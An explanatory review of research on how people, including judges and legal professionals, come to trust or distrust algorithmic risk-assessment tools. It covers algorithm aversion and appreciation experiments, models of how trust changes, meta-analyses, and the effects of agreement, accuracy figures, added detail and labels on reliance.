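The remaining range is narrow enough to show that following the PSA every time would have meant more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, particularly for non-white arrestees. Anyone who considers needless cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date should therefore prefer the judge's unaided decisions. By the formula above, a ratio of 1.63 means wanting cash bail only when the risk of a missed date exceeds 62 per cent. For new violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 is enough to favour the judge, probably because such crime followed only 5 per cent of arrests and most recommendations of cash bail were false positives by that measure. At lower ratios, the data mostly don't favour either the judge or the PSA.

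#### What counts as an error

Courts care whether a released defendant commits another crime, but they see only whether the defendant is arrested for one. If a defendant rated low-risk commits a burglary and isn't caught, the prediction is recorded as correct. This would matter less if arrests missed crimes at random, but police look harder in some places than in others. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested.

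Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model that uses the neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crimes worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where the true offences were known. An observer who checked the model with and without the neighbourhood against arrest records would put more trust in the version that is worse at predicting crime. Missed court dates are safer evidence because the court records them itself, so they don't depend on police patrols.

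Finally, a single accuracy figure may not show which predictions are more often wrong. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's low scores were right 69 per cent of the time and its medium and high scores 61 per cent. The gap can be much larger when reoffending is rare. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a model with an accuracy of 0.7 and a person with an accuracy of 0.6, one defendant in five reoffends, and each is as accurate about defendants who reoffend as about those who don't. The model is still right in 61 per cent of all disagreements, but it is right in 86 per cent of those where it predicts no reoffending and the person predicts reoffending, and in only 28 per cent of those where the predictions are reversed. Someone who knew only the average would follow the model in both kinds of disagreement, even though it is usually wrong when it alone predicts reoffending.

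### How trust changes from one case to the next

The Bayesian observer is an ideal, but a small change turns it into a description of real people. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep the beta distribution and let successes and failures carry different weights. (This is a different Guo from the one behind the reliance framework.) A person's trust is a number between 0 and 1:

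trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The researchers estimate wˢ, wᶠ and the starting values of α and β separately for each person. If all four equal 1, trust equals the observer's estimate of the model's accuracy under a uniform prior.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on what it was a moment ago, failures usually move it more than successes, and it settles down with experience. It settles because α and β keep growing, so each new result changes the ratio less. After many cases, a person working with a model of reliability r ends up at

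long-run trust = r·wˢ ÷ [r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ]

This formula no longer contains the starting values, but it still contains the weights. Given enough cases, a person who starts with too little trust will therefore correct it, but a person who gives failures extra weight will keep trusting the model too little, however many cases they see. The table compares a person who weights successes and failures equally with one who weights failures 2.5 times as heavily as successes, a ratio that Guo and Yang use in an illustration. Both start with α, β and wˢ equal to 1.

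| | After 5 successes and 3 failures | Long run, 70% reliable | Long run, 80% reliable | Long run, 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Failures weigh 2.5 times as much | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The decision threshold already accounts for the harm an error does, so a judge who also treats a more harmful error as stronger evidence of inaccuracy counts that harm twice. The greater harm done by failures therefore doesn't justify the heavier weight. However, a trust rating of 0.48 isn't literally an estimate that the model is right 48 per cent of the time, so the gap between the rows can't be read directly as a mistake.

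Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' warnings were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers took typical parameters from the other 38, adjusted them to the person's first ten ratings, and updated them with one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model by John Lee and Neville Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo, an older Bayesian network by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek. OPTIMo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they take over from the robot, but Guo and Yang removed this input to make the comparison fair.

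An error of 0.072 is small, partly because of the repeated ratings. The error was 0.059 with an update every 2 trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Most people's trust settled early, so using each person's last rating as the prediction might also have worked well, but the comparison didn't include that.

For most participants, the estimated failure weight was larger than the success weight. The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants, based partly on how well the model had predicted their trust, into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the expected course, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however the drones performed. The label "Bayesian" is inexact, since a strict Bayesian would weigh successes and failures equally.

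Other models of trust use different evidence. *TIP* (2023), which extends trust models to teams whose members also learn from one another, mentions two. One, by Soh and colleagues, predicts how trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. The other, by Hu and colleagues, infers trust from brain activity and the skin's electrical response.

All of these describe trust, whereas Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model reliance directly. In their "low trust" model, the chance that a judge defers to the tool when they disagree starts at a personal baseline and falls as the judge sees more errors per case. In another model, a judge defers less often because the tool flags more people than the court can deal with. This would look the same in the records, even though the judge's trust had not changed. Raji and Liu simulated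 decisions under these models with the Dane County data, so their results show what such judges would do but are not evidence that real judges behave this way.

Guo and Yang's model requires a clear success or failure straight after each task. Raji and Liu say their low trust model, as written, doesn't apply where the judge makes the next decision before learning the outcome of the last one, or where detention hides the outcome. Bail hearings usually have both problems.

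## How people react when they see a model err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people react differently to a model's mistake than to the same mistake made by a person, although a careful observer should lower their estimate of accuracy in both cases. In the experiments, the model was more accurate than the human alternative, yet people who had watched it make forecasts were less willing to bet money on it than people who had not. Most of those who could compare the two had seen the model do better. The paper calls this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

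### Betting on a model or a person

In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

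- In the control condition, participants saw no forecasts before the bet.
- In the human condition, they forecast the success of 15 students and saw the true result after each one.
- In the model condition, they made no forecasts but saw the model's, along with the true results.
- In the model-and-human condition, they made forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true results side by side.

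Everyone then had to choose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all of ten further predictions. They would earn $1 for each prediction that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Study 4 repeated this with another participant's forecasts in place of the person's own. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied how the bonus worked. Studies 3a and 3b moved online and changed the task. Participants estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and number of major airports. They practised on ten states and bet on one.

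Human forecasts contained 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97 per cent more in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model make the smaller average error. Even so, in all four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen both perform were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen the model perform. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

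The table shows how much the share of participants who bet on the model fell. The percentage-point drops are approximate because they are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming that about half of all participants bet on the model.

| | Study 1 | Study 4 | Study 3a | Study 3b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Students | Students | Airlines | Airlines |
| Human alternative | Oneself | Another participant | Oneself | Oneself |
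| People who saw both, and saw the model win | 61 of 90 | 60 of 89 | 92 of 99 | 232 of 257 |
| Drop in bets on the model, everyone who saw both | 41 points | 24 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| Drop, only those who saw the model win | 33 points | 17 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5), control | 3.04 | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Confidence, model condition | 2.49 | 2.86 | 3.34 | 3.34 |
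| Confidence, model-and-human condition | 2.63 | 2.87 | 3.29 | 3.36 |

The effect was much weaker in the airline task than in the student task. In Study 3a, confidence in the model hardly differed between conditions, and among people who had seen the model win, the drop in bets on it was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained weaker results in similar earlier studies too, so they repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people as Study 3b and found a significant drop. The effect therefore seems real, but its size varies a great deal. It was smaller in the airline task, where the model's advantage was easier to see, though the two tasks also differed in participants and pay.

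Lower confidence in the model explained part of the drop in bets on the model, but changes in confidence in the human did not. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters still bet on the human, and they did so more often if they had seen the model perform. A five-point rating may be too crude to capture what people felt after seeing the model err.

### Was the loss of confidence justified?

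Part of the loss of confidence was justified, because people had started out expecting far too much. In Study 1, the control group, which had seen neither forecaster perform, thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time. The model would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came that close about 18 per cent of the time. People who had seen both forecasters estimated 37 per cent, and those who had seen only the model estimated 28 per cent. Both groups were still too optimistic, but less so than the control group.

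The practice round of student forecasts also contained little evidence about which forecaster was better. Participants came within 5 percentiles about 14 per cent of the time, so over 15 students they would have averaged 2.1 successes to the model's 2.7, a difference too small to notice reliably. The task was hard. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25 percentiles, compared with 22 for the model and 27 for participants. About a third of the people in Study 1 who saw both forecasters' results saw themselves do at least as well as the model.

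The bets themselves are harder to defend. People in Study 1 who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's success rate at 37 per cent and their own at 32 per cent, a gap close to the true one of 4 points. By these figures the model was the better bet, yet people who had watched the model mostly bet on the human. (They gave the estimates after betting, and an average can hide many individuals who thought they were better than the model.)

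People who had seen only the model made a different mistake and mostly blamed the model for its errors. They estimated its success rate 18 points lower than the control group did, but their own only 4 points lower. If a model built on hundreds of past students rarely gets close, success at business school is probably hard for anyone to predict, so a Bayesian would have become more pessimistic about their own forecasts as well as the model's.

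The airline task is the clearest case of overreaction. More than nine in ten of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, usually by a wide margin. This should have made them more willing to bet on the model, but they became less willing, though only by 10 to 16 points.

### When people see no track record

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and almost exactly right. Some were told it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among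 those told it came from people. The pattern was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways. Logg and colleagues never showed their participants how accurate the algorithm had been. They mostly compared an algorithm's advice with another person's advice, so neither source competed with the participant's own judgement. They also let people move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster.

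Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Dietvorst's Study 3a and asked them to place a bet without seeing any results. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 per cent bet on the algorithm, as did 66 per cent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. This fits Dietvorst's finding that control groups, who had seen no errors either, were more confident in the model than in the human. People seem to trust an algorithm readily until they see it fail. The share who do so varies, however, since by Logg's account Dietvorst's control group for this task was about evenly split.

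People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm combined the guesses of 314 people, and the human adviser was one of those people, chosen at random. For the best accuracy, participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer outright (a weight of 1) and moved halfway towards the person's (a weight of 0.5). They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they underweighted both, but the algorithm by more.

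Professionals may be less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when both groups received algorithm-labelled advice. A judge who sets bail every day is probably more like the professionals, although the experiment did not include judges.

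### Why people hold errors against a model

#### Expecting perfection

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, in every condition in which they were asked. This counts against the explanation that people reject a model that errs because they demand perfect forecasts and believe only a human could make one. In Study 3b, even among participants who thought the model more likely to be perfect, those who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it (55 per cent) than those who had not (63 per cent).

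People did expect far too much, however. The control group in Study 3b thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, and participants got about 2. Such a large disappointment could make people abandon a model even if they never thought a human would be perfect. But *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, an undated paper on similar forecasting tasks, found that people turned away from an AI forecaster when its reported error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it was larger than the error they expected from the AI.

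*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes work by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 16 points then causes a displeasure of 4. A person who misses by 1 point half the time and by 36 points the other half causes an average displeasure of 3.5, even though the person's average error is larger, at 18.5 points. Someone with these feelings would choose the erratic person for the chance of a near-perfect answer. That choice reflects taste more than a misreading of the evidence. The idea does little to explain reactions to a yes-or-no prediction of rearrest, which is either right or wrong.

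#### Believing that a model cannot learn

In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that people may think of an algorithm as a simple, fixed rule. If so, an error would show them that the rule is bad, whereas a person who makes the same error might learn from it. Dietvorst's participants did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. Lombrozo also doubts that "aversion" is the right word, since someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food without disliking Indian food.

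It makes sense to give a person's old errors less weight if that person really does improve, but the participants in Study 1 showed almost no improvement. Those who saw both forecasters missed by an average of 26.7 percentiles in the practice round, and participants as a whole missed by an average of 26.6 in the paid round.

*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested the explanation in seven studies. Participants first confirmed that they thought humans were better able to learn than algorithms, both at judging personality and at recommending medical treatment. In the next study, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality correctly 80 per cent of the time. They trusted the psychologist more (4.99 against 4.62 on a scale of 1 to 7), and a statistical analysis attributed part of the gap to the belief that the psychologist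 would learn more from mistakes.

The researchers then changed the belief by telling some participants that accuracy had been 60 per cent in the first three months, 70 per cent in the first six months and 80 per cent in the first year. Trust in the algorithm was 5.00 when participants read this improving record and 4.48 when they read only that accuracy was 80 per cent. Trust in the psychologist was the same either way. Changing the algorithm's name also led more people to choose it. When people decided whether they or an algorithm would judge the quality of an artwork, 44 per cent chose the algorithm when it was called "an algorithm" and 67 per cent when it was called "a machine learning algorithm".

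The improving record doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of higher recent accuracy. If the figures are cumulative and each month had the same number of cases, the algorithm must have been right 90 per cent of the time in the last six months, so participants had good reason to trust it more than one that was right 80 per cent of the time throughout. The final study mostly avoids this problem. It used a program that chose art for an online gallery. Either 65 per cent of the program's choices had sold over two years, or the share had risen from 55 to 60 to 65 per cent. The improving program had the weaker record overall, yet people were more willing to let it choose for them (48 against 41 on a scale where 100 meant a full preference for the algorithm). Evidence of learning therefore seems to matter in itself, though people still did not prefer the improving algorithm to a curator.

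Reich and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people were more likely to choose an algorithm over a psychologist after learning how accurate it was. With no information about either one's accuracy, 27 per cent chose the algorithm. This rose to 51 per cent when people learned that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and to 66 per cent when they saw an improving record. In Dietvorst's experiments, by contrast, seeing the model's record made people less likely to choose it. An 80 per cent success rate may well be better than people expect of a personality test, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw a model miss its target repeatedly. They also sat through 15 misses instead of reading a single figure. Evidence of imperfect performance can thus raise or lower trust, probably depending on what people expected beforehand.

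People who believe a model doesn't learn are right about most risk assessment tools. The PSA's points stay fixed until its designers revise them, so a judge who notices a recurring error can expect to see it again. But the judge may be wrong to believe that they learn faster than the tool, since judges find out late or never how their decisions turned out.

#### Greater confidence in oneself

Many participants may have chosen their own forecasts because they were confident in themselves, without any particular objection to algorithms. In Logg's airline experiment, people were equally confident in the algorithm whether it competed with them or with another participant, but they rated their own estimates above another participant's, and they bet on the algorithm less often when they could bet on themselves. Similarly, in Study 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues, when a forecast only had to come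 within 20 percentiles of the truth to earn money, people became more confident in themselves but no more confident in the model, and fewer bet on the model than under the other payment rules.

Self-confidence explains why people generally use models too little, but not why they use them even less after seeing them err. In Study 4, people chose between the model and a stranger rather than themselves, and watching the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. Watching the model did not make them more confident in the human forecaster.

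### The size of errors, their timing and recovery

People respond to how large a model's errors are. The experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* told participants the previous error of the AI, of the human forecaster or of both. Aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger, and when the two errors were equal, people did not abandon the AI. The paper calls this updating "quite rational". This result seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people abandoned a model they had seen outperform a human. One likely reason is that these participants read a summary of each forecaster's accuracy, while Dietvorst's had to infer it from individual errors. If so, judges might react more sensibly to a validation study than to their own memories of cases that went wrong. Antoniou also mentions an investment experiment by Germann and Merkle in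 which people cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm.

People do not always forgive human errors either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions initially missed an invalid course. The final schedule was always correct, but participants trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the adviser again. When an AI assistant caught the error, trust in the assistant did not rise. People may expect more of a professional adviser than of themselves or another amateur, which could explain why participants in Dietvorst's studies lost so little confidence in human forecasters. Even so, in Dietvorst's Study 4, seeing a stranger's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in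 the stranger.

Guo and Yang's model of trust predicts that an early error causes a deeper drop in trust than a late one, but that trust ends at the same level. For example, suppose a person starts with a trust of 0.50, weights failures 2.5 times as heavily as successes, and sees one failure in eight cases. If the failure comes first, trust falls from 0.50 to 0.22 and then climbs to 0.70. If it comes last, trust climbs to 0.89 and then falls to 0.70.

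The model also implies how long recovery takes. If T is the level of trust before a failure,

successes needed to recover = (failure weight ÷ success weight) × T ÷ (1 − T)

A person whose trust is at 0.80 needs 4 successes to make up for one failure if they weight successes and failures equally, and 10 if they give failures 2.5 times the weight. A model that is 80 per cent reliable provides only 4 successes per failure on average, so the trust of someone who gives failures the greater weight cannot stay at 0.80.

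People's reactions to an error seem to depend more on the order of a model's results than this model allows. Reich and colleagues found more trust when errors came mostly at the start of a record. They also cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people who watched an algorithm improve at forecasting calls to a call centre became more likely to rely on it. A Bayesian who thought that accuracy could change would also give recent results more weight. Kim and colleagues cite work by Han and Ko in which trust fell sharply after a conspicuous error and later corrections restored only part of it. None of these experiments moved a single error from early to late and kept everything else the same, so they cannot show whether an early error does lasting harm to trust. Dietvorst's experiments cannot show this either, because participants made one bet and had no chance to return to the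 model.

### What two meta-analyses found

Two large reviews published in 2025 pooled experiments that compare reactions to AI and to people. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value here means people favoured AI, and 0.2 and 0.5 conventionally count as small and medium effects.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including the experiments by Dietvorst's and Logg's teams. They found appreciation (d = 0.27) when people think AI is more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. When either condition fails, they found aversion (d = −0.50). Estimating a weight from a photograph meets both conditions fairly well. Setting bail probably fails the second, since many people believe a court should consider each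 defendant as an individual. The two conditions are better at predicting the average effect than the result of any one study. The paper's supplement repeats the analysis without eight outliers. In that analysis, 80 per cent of results are expected to fall between d = −0.14 and d = 0.67 when both conditions hold, so some studies would still find aversion.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). Their published analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows that the aversion weakened from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 to 2023. In the recent studies, people's judgements of competence and performance no longer favoured humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still did. Antoniou's newer experiment fits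 the trend: participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and they did not favour answers labelled as coming from human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots.

Two results from the analysis bear on risk assessment tools, and they conflict. Aversion was stronger than average in law and public safety (−0.45, based on only 28 effect sizes), but close to zero (−0.05) for AI with limited autonomy, which is a closer match for a tool that leaves the decision to a judge. Both figures come from studies of consumers and the public, who may react differently from judges.

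Zehnle and colleagues help to show whether people judge models more harshly than the evidence warrants, although neither review isolates what happens when people see a model err. Aversion was strong (−0.53), as it should be, when the experimenters presented the AI as worse than the human. It was −0.23 when they presented the two as equal and −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, when they presented the AI as better. People therefore respond to performance in the right direction, but they still slightly favour humans when told the two are equal. The airline experiments also suggest that people judge models slightly too harshly. The larger drops in the student experiments are weaker evidence of overreaction, because those participants began with far too much faith in the model and had seen little sign that it was better than they were.

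## What people go by when they cannot see outcomes

Judges seldom learn what released defendants went on to do, and can never learn what detained defendants would have done. They therefore have to decide how far to trust a risk tool from other evidence, such as whether its scores look right or who built it. Such evidence is useful only if it is more likely to be present when a tool is reliable than when it is not, and much of the evidence people use does not meet this condition.

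### Agreement with one's own judgement

People can always check whether a model agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested how much agreement affects reliance. They asked 301 online participants to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. In each of 30 cases, the participant made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final one, without learning the outcome.

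Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases from those where people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80 per cent had given the same answer. That answer was wrong in six of the 20. They then built three equally accurate models that differed in how often they gave the majority answer.

| Number of cases out of 20 | High agreement | Medium agreement | Low agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
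| Model gives the usual answer | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Model and usual answer both right | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the usual answer right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Model right in total | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the last ten cases, where people felt unsure, all three models made identical predictions. Participants who had seen the high-agreement model followed these predictions more than those who had seen the low-agreement model (d = 0.34 for the agreement fraction and 0.49 for the switch fraction). This held for both right and wrong predictions. The high-agreement group also thought their model was more accurate, although all three models had been right 14 times.

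The high-agreement model was the least useful of the three. It made the same six mistakes as most participants, so it could not help them correct any. The low-agreement model was right in all six of those cases, and a typical participant who knew when to follow its advice could have got all 20 cases right. Similarly, a judge who overestimates the danger from unemployed defendants would be reassured by a tool that makes the same mistake.

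Agreement does carry some information if the person's and the model's errors are independent. With m for the model's accuracy and h for the person's, as before,

chance of agreement = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with a 60 per cent accurate model in 58 per cent of cases and with an 80 per cent accurate model in 74 per cent. That difference is fairly easy to notice. But people predict reoffending correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, and at that accuracy they would agree with the two models in 52 and 56 per cent of cases. A judge would need hundreds of cases to tell these rates apart, and even a few errors shared by the judge and a model could outweigh the difference.

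In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Agreement then had no detectable effect of its own on reliance, but accuracy did (d = 0.39 and 0.32 on the same two measures). When people knew nothing about performance, agreement had affected their reliance about as much as this 30-point difference in accuracy did.

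A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Participants relied on the model less when it disagreed with them on cases they felt confident about, but only if the cases where they agreed with it were also ones they felt confident about. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat disagreement on a case they feel confident about as a sign that the model makes obvious mistakes.

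#### The same question with rearrest

The effect may not carry over to predictions of rearrest. For *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 online participants to predict whether defendants sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. They had trained two models that were equally accurate overall but disagreed about some difficult cases. By choosing which model's prediction to show in those cases, they made the predictions agree with some participants in nine out of ten difficult cases, with others in five and with the rest in only one.

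The number of times participants had seen the model agree with them had little effect on how much they relied on it in 15 later cases. Those who had seen five agreements relied on it somewhat more than those who had seen one, but only if they had received no outcome feedback, and nine agreements produced no clear further increase. Among people without feedback, going from one agreement to five also raised confidence in their own predictions by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

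The results may differ partly because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement in difficult cases, where people had less reason to treat their own answer as a test of the model. They also told everyone that the model was well calibrated, which may have worked like the accuracy figure in Lu and Yin's second experiment. The added confidence is worrying because participants were right in only 45 per cent of the difficult cases. A judge who becomes surer of a doubtful decision because the tool agrees may stop looking for reasons to change it, and measuring how often people switch answers would not detect this.

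### Stated accuracy

A stated accuracy figure is better evidence than agreement, because it summarises outcomes that somebody did observe. Developers usually calculate it on cases they kept out of the model's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how laypeople combine this figure with the accuracy they see for themselves. They measured trust by asking people and by counting how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on the observed accuracy.

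A careful observer would also give a stated accuracy figure less weight as they see more outcomes. Suppose one tool's developers report an accuracy of 60 per cent and another's report 90 per cent, and a court gives each figure the same weight as 20 cases it has observed itself. If both tools then get 14 of 20 local cases right, the court's estimates should be 65 and 80 per cent, which halves the gap. If both instead get 140 of 200 right, the estimates should be 69 and 72 per cent, and the developers' figures would hardly matter. When the court cannot see outcomes, the stated figure keeps its full influence.

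People also respond to the confidence level shown with a model's prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that these levels significantly affect how accurate people believe the model to be. Judging accuracy this way is reasonable if about 90 per cent of the predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are correct, but a user who sees no outcomes cannot check that.

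Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead someone who has nothing to compare it with. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam and was right 93.7 per cent of the time. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was less accurate than simply predicting that everyone would pass, which would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

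### Added detail

Correll and colleagues used this model to test whether "trust junk", material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone to assess it, increases reliance. They randomly assigned 83 online participants to one of three displays:

- The barest display gave the model's prediction, a profile of the candidate and basic information about the model's origin.
- A second display added statistics about the model's accuracy.
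- The fullest display also had charts of how the candidate compared with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the added information was correct, but it hid how the model worked. The profiles and charts covered features such as grades, which suggested that the model used them, but it used only race and gender. The three similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most of the Black men in the data had passed, so showing real results made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

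Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those with the fullest display agreed with 82.6 per cent of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3 per cent. Reliance rose about as much for wrong predictions as for predictions in general, so the extra material made people more willing to follow the model but did not help them spot its mistakes.

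Average trust was 25.3 with the fullest display and 16.8 with the barest, and with only the added statistics it fell in between. The statistics did affect how fair people thought the model was with respect to race. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 3.9 with the barest display and 4.8 with either of the others. With the barest display, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems involving race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was using.

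The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. The experiment also used an extreme model, chosen because any trust in it would be hard to defend. But people can add charts to a bad model's display as easily as to a good one's, so the amount of detail is not evidence of reliability. A risk report with a page of charts deserves more trust than a bare score only if the charts include results that could have been evidence against the tool.

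### The label

People also react to whether an assessment comes from a person or a model. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 online participants ten loan applicants, each with a predicted chance of repaying. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had made the same ones. Four of the ten predictions wrongly treated a good applicant as a bad risk. These errors fell equally on men and women for half the participants, and only on women for the other half.

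Participants rated the model as less accurate than the analyst (d = −0.27), less fair (−0.33) and harder to understand (−0.41), and were less willing to have their own bank use it (−0.53). In their comments, 11 people praised the analyst and two praised the model. Two participants called the analyst fair after seeing the analyst wrongly reject every creditworthy woman.

Unlike most of the experiments described here, this one showed every participant the true outcome after each prediction. Ratings of the model and the analyst hardly differed before the first error. They diverged afterward, but the difference was statistically significant only among participants who saw errors that all affected women. The label therefore seems to have changed how people interpreted bad outcomes more than it served as a substitute for outcomes they couldn't see.

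Judging the model more harshly than the analyst is partly defensible. A model that rejects every creditworthy woman it assesses may well be following a fixed rule that will affect every later applicant, whereas an analyst might respond to a complaint. This could justify rating the model as less fair or less suitable for a bank, but not as less accurate, because the model and the analyst had both been right six times out of ten.

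### Legal professionals

If the label mainly affects how people react to errors, people who see no errors should show little prejudice against a model. The largest experiment with legal professionals, *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), fits this prediction. It surveyed 1,019 people in the United States in late 2022. About 42 per cent were lawyers or law students, 31 per cent were paralegals and 29 per cent had worked in law enforcement, with some in more than one group. Fewer than 3 per cent were judges.

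In the first of three experiments, respondents read short descriptions of eight defendants from Broward County and estimated each one's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate, which was the same for everyone, and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm.

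Respondents gave the algorithm's estimate about 6 per cent more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 per cent more than the survey's, but 79 per cent gave more weight to their own view than to the advice. The algorithm's small lead over the judge was not statistically significant when measured by how close the final estimate came to the advice. An earlier experiment by Kennedy's team with a national sample had found the same 6 per cent preference for the algorithm over the judge, so legal work does not seem to have made people much more or less receptive to the algorithm.

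The other two experiments described a single case each:

- Respondents decided whether to issue a search warrant after a source said it was 75 per cent sure of having identified a robbery suspect. Support was about 5 per cent higher when the source was facial recognition software or an eyewitness than when it was an anonymous informant.
- Respondents sentenced a defendant who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offence. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two. Respondents stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or prosecutor than when it came from a judge or an algorithm.

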